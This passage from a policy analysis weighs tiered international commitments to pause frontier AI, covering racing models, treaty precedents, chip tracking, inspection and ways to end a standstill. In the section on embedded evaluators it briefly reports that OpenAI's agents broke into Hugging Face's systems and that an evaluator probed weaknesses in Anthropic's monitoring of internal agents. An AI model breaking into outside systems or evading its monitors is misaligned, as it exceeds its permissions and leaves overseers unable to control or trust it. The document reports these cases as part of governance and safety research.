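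The biggest omission is competition. In the example, hold-outs benefit from the restraint of others but don't take their customers.

### Competing for a prize

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026), a November working paper, models competition among three equal developers. Each decides what share of its compute to spend on making its models more capable, spends 5% on safety research, and uses the rest to serve customers. They start with AI that can automate machine learning engineering and finish when AI surpasses human scientists in every field.

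At full speed, developers spend half their compute on capabilities. They finish in 18 months and run a 75% risk of catastrophe, figures that Gan takes from a scenario by the AI Futures Project. A catastrophe at any developer ruins all three. If they survive, they compete for a commercial prize worth half the industry's value at that point. Finishing early raises a developer's chance of winning the prize, to 55% if it finishes a year ahead of two rivals that are tied.

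Slowing down gives safety research time to catch up. But a developer that slows down alone reduces its chance of winning, and a racing developer ignores most of the danger that its speed creates for the others. An extra month of delay therefore has to remove 33 times as much danger to be worthwhile for a racing developer as it would if the three developers decided together.

If the three developers followed the common rule that was best for them jointly, they would cut capability research to 0.06% of their compute. They would take 69 months to finish, and the risk would fall to 6%. Without enforcement, a pledge to keep this pace would not last, because each developer would gain by speeding up.

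If only one developer slowed to this pace, its rivals would reduce their research from 50% of compute to 35%, and the risk would fall to 57%. That is about a quarter of the improvement that the common rule achieves. If two developers formed a core group and the third kept racing at full speed, the risk would still be about 39% by the same calculation.

In Gan's model, the race would slow under either a common rule that binds every developer or an ideal form of open source, in which developers publish all their findings about capabilities immediately so that nobody can get ahead. Real developers publish late and keep some research to themselves, and their findings also reach foreign rivals, which the model leaves out. The only danger in the model is loss of control over AI, so it excludes the harm that criminals could do with published research.

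The White House Accord leaves developers free to choose their own pace, so in this model it would not slow the race. Even if its audits led them all to spend 25% of their compute on safety, they would respond by raising capability research to 75%. The risk would fall to 54%, compared with 4% with the same safety spending and a common rule.

There is little reason to trust the exact figures. Gan chose the strength of the competition to make developers in the model race at the assumed speed, so the model is not evidence that real developers race that fast. If the risk at full speed is 25% instead of 75%, the common rule still reduces it to about 4%, but the gain is much smaller.

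The result on voluntary pledges is also limited. It is evidence against a bare promise, but the model doesn't test an agreement with a threshold and penalties. Developers in the model choose one pace and keep to it, so they can't agree to slow down on condition that the others do, or resume if someone cheats. Gan leaves the detection of cheating to a companion paper.

### When the wider group resumes

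The main weakness of a tiered commitment for AI is that the wider group can resume development while the core group is still bound. In the eight-developer example, core group members still gain 0.2 each after the standstill ends. But if each developer that resumes takes customers and staff worth 0.1 from every core group member, four of them would take 0.4 and turn each member's gain into a loss of 0.2.

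The gap could also grow quickly. Gan assumes that developers' total computing capacity doubles every six months. If the wider group's training runs grew at that rate from the old limit, they would be 16 times the core group's limit after two years.

*Political Economy of the Kyoto Protocol* (Barrett, 1998) asks why a country would invest in cutting emissions if nothing could prevent others from abandoning the treaty later, and notes that countries can "reason backwards". Developers will reason the same way. A developer that expects its rivals to overtake it may avoid the core group, or join it intending to withdraw when the standstill ends. If the wider group suspects this, the core group's promise will do little to reassure it.

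A developer might still join the core group because it thinks the danger is very high, or because it expects to fall behind anyway. A developer that can't afford the next generation of training runs gives up little by promising not to do them, so the core group could attract the companies whose restraint matters least.

### A permanent restraint that costs little

One way to protect the core group is to make its permanent promise narrow enough to keep after rivals' temporary limits expire. For example, both tiers could accept a two-year limit on training compute, and only the core group would also accept the permanent ban, suggested earlier for every developer, on letting AI systems train their successors without human approval.

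Barrett's advice on climate treaties supports dividing the problem this way. He would replace a single treaty on all greenhouse gases with separate but linked agreements on individual gases and industries, each enforced in the way that suits it best. Under a single treaty, he argues, the part that is hardest to enforce holds back the rest.

The delays from even a narrow promise can add up. In the earlier hypothetical example, a 90-day wait before using a new model for research delayed the next generation by about 23 days. A core developer that produced two generations a year would fall 46 days further behind each year, or about three months in two years, and could lose its lead. A 14-day wait would delay it by about a week a year, but would also achieve very little.

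A promise to require human approval has a similar problem. It is a minor burden while people do most of the research, but it could become a severe handicap if rivals let AI systems do nearly everything, which is also when the promise would be most valuable.

A narrow promise may also change nothing. Countries nearly always comply with their treaties, but Barrett notes that they may sign only those they would have followed anyway. If every developer already requires human approval and expects to continue, a permanent promise adds little beyond some protection against a change of mind.

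### Releasing the core group

The agreement could also release the core group from its limit if the wider group exceeds that limit, much as an escalator clause does when an outsider breaks a limit. The simplest version would release the core group completely, but the permanent restraint would then probably end soon after the standstill, leaving only one tier in practice.

A partial release would preserve more of the restraint. For example, the core group's limit could rise to half the compute of the largest training run completed by any developer outside the group. If a wider group developer used 8 × 10^26 FLOP, core developers could use up to 4 × 10^26 (both figures are invented). The core group would stay behind, but it wouldn't keep falling further behind. However, its limit would rise as fast as the most ambitious developer scaled up, so the limit would no longer cap what AI can do.

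A release clause could also discourage the wider group from resuming. In the example without competition, wider group members that resume get 1.2 each if the core group keeps restraining itself, and 0 if it resumes too. The core group would prefer to keep restraining itself, since its members still gain 0.2 each, so its threat to resume is hard to believe. The threat becomes believable once rivals that resume start taking the core group's customers.

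Conditional promises on climate have a poor record. In 1992 the European Community proposed a tax on carbon and energy that would apply only if other rich countries, especially the United States and Japan, adopted the same tax. Barrett thought there was no chance of this, so the condition meant that Europe was not prepared to act. In 2007 the European Union promised to cut its emissions by 20% by 2020, and by 30% if the United States and other industrialised countries agreed to do the same. Barrett doubted that this offer would change those countries' behaviour either.

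Core developers could misuse a release clause in a similar way, by accepting a permanent limit that they expect to escape as soon as the standstill ends. The clause would test their intentions better if it released them only after a rival had exceeded the limit by a wide margin, rather than as soon as the rival was free to resume.

### How the Montreal Protocol treated latecomers and outsiders

The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which protects the ozone layer by phasing out CFCs and related chemicals, is the most successful example of a treaty that put countries that stayed out at a disadvantage. It also had two tiers. Developing countries that used little of these chemicals had a ten-year grace period and easier limits at first, but they had to reach the same permanent limits as rich countries. From 1990, rich countries paid into a fund that covered the developing countries' costs, and by July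 2007 it had received $2.27 billion.

The protocol also banned members from trading the chemicals, or products that contained them, with countries outside it. The market left to outsiders shrank as more countries joined, and Inside Climate News' *Why the Paris Climate Agreement Might be Doomed to Fail* describes a tipping point after which the rest had little choice but to join. Barrett reports that members never had to impose the ban, because the threat was enough. Members also successfully used a hint of trade restrictions against Russia when it later suggested that it might not comply.

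Countries believed the threat to ban imports from outsiders because members stood to gain by carrying it out. If members had kept buying from outsiders, production would have moved abroad, which economists call leakage. The ban would have protected both the ozone layer and the members' manufacturers.

AI would have a form of leakage too, because if members stopped improving their models, customers would move to a hold-out with better ones. Members would therefore gain if their governments kept the hold-out's models off the market. The governments would be more hesitant, because they would be denying their own businesses the best available AI. A hold-out with a large home market, such as a Chinese developer, might also lose little from such a ban.

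The ozone problem was also easier because manufacturers could replace CFCs with other chemicals at modest cost, and the companies that made CFCs were the best placed to sell the replacements. AI developers have no comparable substitute for more capable models.

The grace period is harder to copy. Developing countries started with weaker limits and moved towards the rich countries' limits, whereas the wider group in the AI design starts with the core group's limit and later leaves it. AI developers could follow the protocol by turning the standstill into a grace period, after which the permanent restraint would apply to everyone. This would solve the core group's problem, but developers that object to any permanent limit would refuse to sign.

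### Denying chips to outsiders

Scher and colleagues' draft treaty covers non-members in much more detail than the companies' own proposals do. It would encourage countries to join with offers of security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses. Members would restrict exports of AI chips and chipmaking equipment to countries outside the agreement. They could also impose economic sanctions and visa bans and, if necessary, disrupt an outsider's attempt to build superintelligence. Disruption could easily lead to a wider conflict, so it is a risky basis for an agreement meant to make the world safer.

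This plan would need some pressure on outsiders. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months. If the United States and China paused together, the next country would probably need a couple of years to catch up. A two-year standstill could therefore end just as an outsider caught up.

Chips are a good target for export controls because frontier training takes thousands of them and few companies can make them. But the controls don't remove chips an outsider already owns, and they cost the seller money. Barrett describes a similar problem with the Kyoto Protocol, which let members suspend a country's right to trade emission permits if it broke its limit. Suspending a large seller would have raised the price for every country that needed to buy, so the buyers had reason to object. Chipmakers and their governments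 might be just as reluctant to give up a large customer.

China already faces restrictions on chips, so threatening to continue them gives it little new reason to join. Offering to relax them would be more persuasive, perhaps for chips in monitored data centres. Scher and colleagues' proposal would already require members to keep any group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s (worth about $500,000 in 2025) in monitored facilities.

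Members would also have to decide which outsiders deserve punishment. Barrett thinks trade sanctions are fair against free riders but not against every country that stays out. He thinks the Montreal Protocol's payments to developing countries made its threats fairer. Cutting off chips to a country with no frontier developer would be hard to justify, unless companies from elsewhere were using it as a base.

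### Keeping developers in the core group

In the eight-developer example, penalties for outsiders would keep the wider group together fairly easily. A wider group member gains 0.28 by leaving if the others carry on, so any penalty above 0.28 would deter it. A core group member gains 0.70 by leaving the agreement completely, so only a penalty above 0.70 would keep it in.

But a core group member can also gain 0.42 by moving to the wider group, and a penalty for outsiders doesn't deter this because the developer would still belong to one of the groups. To prevent the move, core developers would have to receive a benefit worth more than 0.42 that the wider group doesn't get.

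The same problem arises when the standstill ends. If the penalties then applied to everyone without a permanent restraint, developers in the wider group would have to accept a permanent limit or be punished. Expecting this, many would never sign. If the penalties didn't apply to them, they could resume freely, and the core group would be no better protected than before.

Rewards for the core group would avoid this, but someone has to pay for them. Barrett found that compensation in the Montreal Protocol partly shifted the problem to persuading rich countries to keep paying. The wider group would be similarly tempted to stop paying the core group once the standstill ended. A government could instead give core developers a dependable income by reserving its AI contracts for them, but it would then have to keep buying their models after the wider group had produced better ones.

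## Checking compliance and ending the standstill

Penalties and rewards work only if members can tell who has kept to the limit. Members also need this information when they decide how to end the standstill, because a developer that suspects its rivals of cheating will want to resume immediately.

### What inspectors need to establish

Both tiers face the same limit during the standstill, so inspectors have to establish the same three things about every developer: that it is not carrying out a prohibited training run, that its models have not passed its baseline (the level at which it promised to stop), and that it has not moved the work to someone outside the agreement.

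A large training run leaves physical evidence, since it occupies thousands of chips for weeks. Exceeding a capability baseline leaves less, because a developer may be able to improve a model without a large run. Inspectors would need to test each developer's models on the first day of the standstill and repeat the tests at intervals. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) includes tests for "unexplained capability gains" among 28 possible ways to verify limits on research. A gain gives inspectors a reason to look more closely, though it doesn't prove cheating, because the developer may have found a permitted way to get more out of an old model.

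Moving work elsewhere is the hardest violation to trace. A developer could rent chips abroad, lend researchers to a hold-out, or quietly pay a start-up to train a model and buy the company later. Inspectors would have to follow contracts, payments and people as well as chips.

After the wider group's standstill ends, inspectors must keep checking the core group, whose developers could now also move their work to the wider group. Suppose that C, in the wider group, resumes training and licenses its new model to A, in the core group. A has trained nothing above its limit but now has a better model, so the agreement should specify whether A may use it. If the core group's limit rises with the largest run outside it, as in the release clause described earlier, C must also keep reporting the size of its runs. The wider group's duty to report should therefore continue after its standstill ends.

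### Counting chips and finding hidden ones

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) sorts the methods in eight verification proposals by purpose. (A GPU is the kind of chip that does most AI training.) Some methods stop monitored chips from being used to break the rules, some bring new chips under monitoring, and some find hidden chips. Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for hidden chips to fail first as dangerous models come to need less compute.

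New chips are fairly easy to count because so few companies can make them. TSMC, a Taiwanese manufacturer, produces almost all of the most advanced chips. Three firms make the memory these chips need, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print their finest patterns. Monitors could follow each chip from the factory to a data centre, and governments could halt production at any factory that refused to cooperate.

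Existing chips are a bigger problem. The research organisation Epoch AI has traced the owners of 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace all but roughly a million of the others. Knowing who owns a chip also doesn't reveal where it is. Epoch AI's survey of data centres located 15% of the chips, although it looked only for large, visible sites.

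Satellites can find a data centre by its cooling equipment. A facility with about 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips uses 10 megawatts and needs cooling towers or large chillers that are unusual for a building of its size. With 1,000 chips, the equipment resembles a hospital's or a supermarket's. A facility with 100 chips fits in a 12-metre container. In one test, an automated classifier found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed every smaller one.

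The next table shows how long hidden clusters of these sizes would need to reach two possible limits, if each chip performs 10^15 operations a second and training achieves 40% of this speed.

| Hidden chips | Can satellites find them if nobody disguises the site? | Time to reach 10^24 FLOP | Time to reach 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| **100,000** | Yes | 7 hours | 29 days |
| **10,000** | Usually | 3 days | 9.5 months |
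| **1,000** | Probably not | 29 days | 8 years |
| **100** | No | 9.5 months | 79 years |

A limit of 10^26 would be much easier to police than the 10^24 limit in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues. To break the higher limit, a cheat would need either a cluster that satellites can probably find or more time than a two-year standstill allows. Breaking the lower limit could take under ten months with chips that fit in a container. The strictest limits therefore depend most on informants and intelligence agencies.

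Concealing a site makes it harder to detect, whatever its size. Koopmanschap and Barten think nobody can rule out a disguised site with 10,000 to 100,000 chips. Their 10,000-chip figure rests on a single study of public data, so governments with better satellites and spies may detect more.

### Watching the chips that developers declare

Once inspectors know about a data centre, they can station people there, install tamper-proof cameras and measure its electricity use and network traffic. They could also make surprise visits. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets its members demand short-notice inspections that the host can't refuse, but none has ever done so.

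If inspectors still can't tell what the chips are doing, they can have the site switched off and check that it stays off. This is a reliable last resort but an expensive one, because the developer also loses its income from existing models.

Monitoring built into the hardware would be less disruptive. A chip could report its location, keep a record of its work or stop running when its licence expires. Inspectors could also rerun samples of a training run on their own chips to check that the developer described it honestly. Rerunning samples wouldn't reveal a run the developer never declared, so inspectors would also have to account for all the time the developer's chips were in use.

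Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, writes that chip monitoring has yet to move beyond prototypes and demonstrations and must withstand attacks by governments. Koopmanschap and Barten treat a combination of inspectors, cameras and hardware monitoring as technically sufficient for declared sites, but this is more an assumption than a tested result. They do not address legal and commercial obstacles, or how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement.

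### Watching the people

Their lists include on-site inspectors but not the embedded evaluators that Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to admit. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes two early trials. In March 2026 one METR employee spent three weeks trying to defeat some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its internal AI agents, and found several previously unknown weaknesses. That summer, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI investigating how its agents had broken into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. The evaluators couldn't question the model involved, and they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable.

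METR later spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, longer than the earlier visits, but none of these visits tested whether a company was keeping to a limit on training. Charnock and colleagues think embedded evaluators could eventually do this. They recommend assessing continuously, publishing reports at least every quarter, and letting developers remove sensitive information but not unfavourable findings.

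Under a tiered commitment, evaluators would also have to tell a company's competitors whether it had complied. Developers will be nervous about anyone who sees their research and reports to their competitors. The evaluators could limit the risk of leaks by telling a shared body only whether they had found a violation, and giving it the evidence only if someone disputed the finding.

Evaluators inside one company can't see what its former employees do elsewhere. Scher suggests interviewing researchers and rewarding whistleblowers. The American financial regulator already rewards whistleblowers with 10–30% of the penalties it collects. A company could also have at least five employees from different divisions regularly sign statements that no forbidden research is under way. These methods are feasible because probably only thousands or tens of thousands of people are able to advance frontier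 AI.

Interviews matter most for limits on research, which chip counts can't enforce. About half the new algorithms used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 took the equivalent of fewer than eight H100s to develop. But interviews will reveal less as AI systems take over the research, since a company can copy an AI researcher without hiring anyone.

Members of a two-year standstill that starts soon would have to rely on declarations of chips, inspectors at large data centres, embedded evaluators, interviews and whistleblowers. These need trained people and legal access more than new technology. Secure monitoring inside chips would probably take years, because engineers have to design it into a new generation and companies must then replace or closely guard the old chips. Such monitoring suits the permanent restraint better, and members could use the standstill to build it.

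### Why the time to respond gets shorter

Inspectors also need to discover cheating early enough for the other members to respond. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models this problem for two countries, a leader and a follower six months behind. Both agree to stop improving their AI for 36 months but continue safety research. Meanwhile, they keep adding chips, doubling their compute every six months.

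If the follower cheats, it makes progress through its own research and by learning from the leader:

follower's monthly progress = own research + 10.6% of the remaining gap

At first, 81% of the follower's progress comes from learning from the leader. It has less to learn as the gap closes, so a follower that cheats on the first day needs 12 months to catch the frozen leader, even though it was only six months behind.

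A secret project's research goes faster the later in the pause it starts. Gan assumes that research capacity grows with the square root of compute, so research capacity doubles every year. A project that starts two years into the pause therefore has four times the research capacity of one that starts on the first day, and it needs only 5.7 months to catch the leader, although the gap hasn't changed.

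Would the two countries pay for enough monitoring to deter cheating? Each gets a payoff of 2.5 if both pause and 1.0 if both race. A country that cheats successfully gets 3.2. If inspectors catch it in time, its rival restarts development and both get 1.0.

Let m be the average monthly rate at which inspectors would discover a secret project, and w the number of months they have. The chance that they miss it is e^(−mw). Cheating doesn't pay if

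1.0 + 2.2 × e^(−mw) ≤ 2.5

which means that mw must be at least ln(2.2/1.5), or 0.383. Monitoring costs each country 27m. Each gains 1.5 from pausing instead of racing, so neither will accept a value of m above 1.5/27, or 0.0556. Both conditions can hold only if w is at least 0.383/0.0556, or about 6.9 months.

| Months into the pause | Months a cheat needs to catch the leader | Payoff from pausing, after paying for monitoring |
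|---|---|---|
| **0** | 12.0 | 1.64 |
| **6** | 10.3 | 1.49 |
| **12** | 8.6 | 1.30 |
| **18** | 7.1 | 1.04 |
| **24** | 5.7 | 0.70 |

In the model, racing has a payoff of 1.0, so by month 24 both countries would rather race than pay for the monitoring they need. They would cooperate only until month 18.9, when the catch-up time falls below 6.9 months. A two-year standstill would run about five months past that point.

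The next table shows how the date moves when Gan changes one thing at a time.

| Change from the baseline | Last month in which the model supports cooperation |
|---|---|
| **None** | 18.9 |
| **The follower verifiably matches the leader's safety research** | 25.5 |
| **Monitoring costs half as much** | 31.8 |
| **Monitoring costs twice as much** | Never |
| **The leader needs two months to restart** | 10.9 |
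| **Compute doubles every three months** | 10.9 |
| **The follower has as much compute as the leader** | Never |
| **The rivals are equal, and a 12-month lead is decisive** | 12.4 |

Matched safety research makes the pause safer and therefore more valuable to both countries. The gains from matched safety research and cheaper monitoring are not cumulative, so 31.8 comes from halving the monitoring cost alone. The model also stops applying at 31.8, because the leader would then restart on schedule before a cheater could overtake it.

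These months are not forecasts. Gan chose the payoffs and monitoring costs for illustration, and took the follower's lag and catch-up time from a scenario by the AI Futures Project. The baseline also assumes catching up with the frozen leader is valuable in itself. In the same calibration, a follower that cheated from the first day would overtake the leader, but after restarting, the leader would still reach the most advanced level of AI first.

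The payoffs assume milder risks than the scenario does. With the scenario's risks, the model supports cooperation only from month 6.1 to month 10.4. Before month 6.1, a race is so dangerous that the leader would rather keep waiting than restart, so its threat to respond isn't believable.

At the minimum level of monitoring needed to deter cheating, a secret project would still succeed 68% of the time. The monitoring deters cheating only because the consequences of getting caught are so severe. Developers that fear catastrophe from a single violation would want monitoring that makes success far less likely.

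Even so, the mechanism matters for a tiered commitment because the leading American companies are more like the near-equal rivals in the table than like the baseline pair. A permanent restraint would also outlast any of these dates unless monitoring kept getting cheaper. Limiting the number of chips as well as their use would stop the shrinkage in the model, but it would be a much greater sacrifice because developers need more chips to serve more customers.

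### Waiting has a cost too

Gan counts time from the start of a pause. Barnett, who works with Scher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues that delaying a pause is also dangerous, because governments may lose the ability to impose one.

Some of the losses would be reversible. Governments that refuse inspections can change their minds, and engineers can repair a monitoring system that someone has defeated. It would be difficult to gather widely scattered chips again, or to erase knowledge of how to train one model across many small, distant sites. Barnett considers better algorithms and the creation of a catastrophically dangerous model almost impossible to reverse.

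A dangerous model is hard to contain because only a few chips are needed to run it, even though training it may take 10,000 to 100,000. Nobody can yet prove that a developer has deleted a model. Ordinary training produces many copies of the weights on different chips, and the weights of the largest openly published models take up about a terabyte, which fits on a cheap portable drive. If a developer passes the limit, the others can punish it but can't be sure of undoing the breach.

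Barnett recommends that governments start tracking chips, keep chipmaking concentrated in a few places, fund research on monitoring, require developers to report capabilities, and begin exchanging information with rivals. These steps would not commit governments to a pause, but they would help enforce a standstill, and many of them would take longer than negotiating one.

The argument's weakness is that it doesn't establish how soon governments must act. Barnett acknowledges that there are no clear points of no return and concludes that governments should be cautious and act early. That is reasonable for measures that impose little burden, such as a register of chips, but less persuasive for more burdensome ones, such as discouraging sales of AI chips to small buyers. Discouraging those sales would push smaller firms towards renting from a few large companies.

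### Defining the limit by breakout time

A limit could specify how much time members would have to stop a violator, instead of how much compute a developer may use. Breakout time is how long a capable violator would need to get from what the agreement allows to something it prohibits. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran used this idea, restricting centrifuges and enriched uranium so that Iran would need about a year, instead of two or three months, to produce enough material for one bomb.

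For AI, negotiators would first choose a dangerous capability, such as fully automated AI research. They would then estimate the breakout time, the shortest time a skilled team would need to reach that capability from the best permitted model with the chips it could obtain. If inspectors needed four months to discover a secret project and governments needed six to stop it (both figures are invented), the breakout time would have to exceed ten months. Negotiators could lengthen it by lowering the permitted capability or the number of chips each developer may hold.

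This is a better way to choose a limit than picking a round number of FLOP, because it ties the limit to the speed of inspection. Members with slow inspectors would need a stricter limit, which they could relax as inspection improved. It also helps when better algorithms make compute caps less effective, since members would tighten the limit whenever a discovery shortened the breakout time.

But the estimate is much harder to make for AI. Experts could calculate how fast a given number of centrifuges would enrich uranium, and each kilogram took about the same work as the one before. AI progress may accelerate as models help with research, so the last stage could be the fastest. If negotiators aim for three years and their estimate is three times too long, they have only one year.

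Tightening the limit could also require developers to stop using models they already have, and inspectors couldn't confirm that every copy was gone. A developer in the wider group may accept a two-year halt but not the risk of losing an existing product. It would probably be wiser to estimate breakout time at each review and respond by restricting chips or adding inspectors before tightening the limit.

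### Five ways to end the standstill

*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) distinguishes relaxation conditions, which raise the limit, from termination conditions, which end the agreement. Finke judges possible conditions by how well they track the real risk, how easily members can verify that they have been met, how much freedom they leave governments, and how well they have worked in earlier treaties. A fixed date is easy to verify and has good precedents, but it is unrelated to safety. Progress in preparing for the risks tracks safety best, but it is harder to verify and has little precedent. None of the treaties in his survey names an achievement that would end it.

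The table compares how five ways of ending a standstill would work if one party delayed the decision, if members disputed whether AI had become safe enough, or if an outsider passed the limit.

| Ending | A party delays | Members dispute a safety finding | An outsider passes the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Fixed date** | The limit still ends on time | The limit ends anyway | Members wait for the date unless they can withdraw |
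| **Safety condition** | The limit continues | The limit continues until someone settles the dispute | Members stay bound, though they are no safer |
| **Vote** | The result depends on what happens without a decision | The majority decides | Members can respond once they have voted |
| **Automatic conversion** | The limit becomes permanent | The limit becomes permanent | More developers become permanently bound as the outsider advances |
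| **Gradual rise in the cap** | The next increase goes ahead | The next increase goes ahead unless members stop it | The planned increases may be too slow |

#### A date or a safety condition

A fixed end date favours anyone who wants the limit to end. As Finke also expects, developers may prepare before that date for a burst of training. Inspectors should therefore watch for stockpiles of chips and data in the last months, even if the agreement doesn't prohibit them.

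A safety condition has the opposite effect, because the limit stays until members agree that they have met the condition. A developer that benefits from the limit could refuse to accept any evidence that the condition has been met. Finke points out that if the condition were a period without AI accidents, somebody could deliberately cause an accident to prolong the limit.

Good evidence can also turn out to be wrong. In one study, testers spent 3,000 hours attacking a protected AI system, and no tester got harmful answers in all ten test cases. When the researchers invited the public to try, several people succeeded in all ten within five days. If members had raised the limit after the private test, they could have lowered it again a week later, but they couldn't have undone whatever a developer learned in between.

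An expert council could settle such disputes, but governments may not accept its judgement because they might prioritise different risks. Some might care most about AI escaping human control, while others worry more about unemployment or terrorism. The agreement should at least specify the tests, who carries them out and how long members have to challenge a result.

#### A vote or automatic conversion

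A vote lets members consider evidence that nobody foresaw when they signed. Its effect depends on how many votes are needed and on what happens if members don't reach that number. A unanimity rule would let a single member bargain over renewal, as governments did at the WTO, while a majority rule like the one used for the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1995 would not.

Finke recommends a five-year limit for an agreement among NATO members and China. During that time, a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing the agreement. If the parties couldn't agree on the conditions by the end of the five years, they could extend the agreement for two years or end it. This would give scientists time to work out what safe development requires, so negotiators wouldn't have to guess at the start.

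The plan is vulnerable because a party that simply wants to resume can reject every proposed condition for five years and then refuse the extension. Finke suggests that agreement from a named subset of the parties could be enough, which would help if those were the parties whose participation mattered most. But AI companies now change so quickly that five years is a very long time to keep the same subset.

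If the standstill automatically became a permanent commitment, it would be the grace period described earlier, which reluctant developers would refuse to accept. Automatic conversion could still work if developers could opt out by giving notice before a set date. Leaving would be easy enough to reassure a reluctant developer, but it would have to leave publicly, which would give its rivals some warning.

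#### Raising the cap in steps

Raising the cap gradually avoids a date on which everyone resumes at once. If the standstill caps training runs at 10^26 FLOP and the wider group's cap then doubles every year, that cap would reach 4 × 10^26 after two years. Without a cap, the wider group's training runs could reach 16 × 10^26 in the same time if they grew as fast as compute does in Gan's model. Under the rising cap, the core group would fall behind much more slowly, and inspectors would keep their access because there would still be a limit to check.

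Members would also gain less from delay. Those that wanted to resume fully would get only the next increase, and those that wanted a permanent freeze couldn't get one by blocking a decision. If members disputed a safety finding, a majority could postpone one increase for, say, six months. A schedule like this is probably the best default for the wider group. The danger is that the cap would keep rising even if nobody had learned how to make the larger models safe, and better algorithms would add to what each increase allows.

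#### When somebody else breaks out

Each of these endings needs a separate rule for an outsider's breakout. Finke would let a party withdraw on four months' notice after extraordinary events. He chose this period partly because the fastest frontier data centre so far took about four months to build, so the parties could respond before a newcomer was ready. He would omit the clause if no outsider had a realistic chance of developing frontier AI, because countries have used such clauses controversially in other treaties.

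Four months' notice may be reasonable when an outsider openly starts building a data centre, but it is too long when a member has cheated in secret. In Gan's baseline, a four-month delay before the leader restarts is acceptable only if a cheat would need at least 10.9 months to catch up, and the catch-up time falls below that within the first six months of the pause. The agreement should therefore let members suspend the limit much faster after inspectors confirm a violation, perhaps within days, and keep the longer notice for withdrawals that rest on a member's own judgement.
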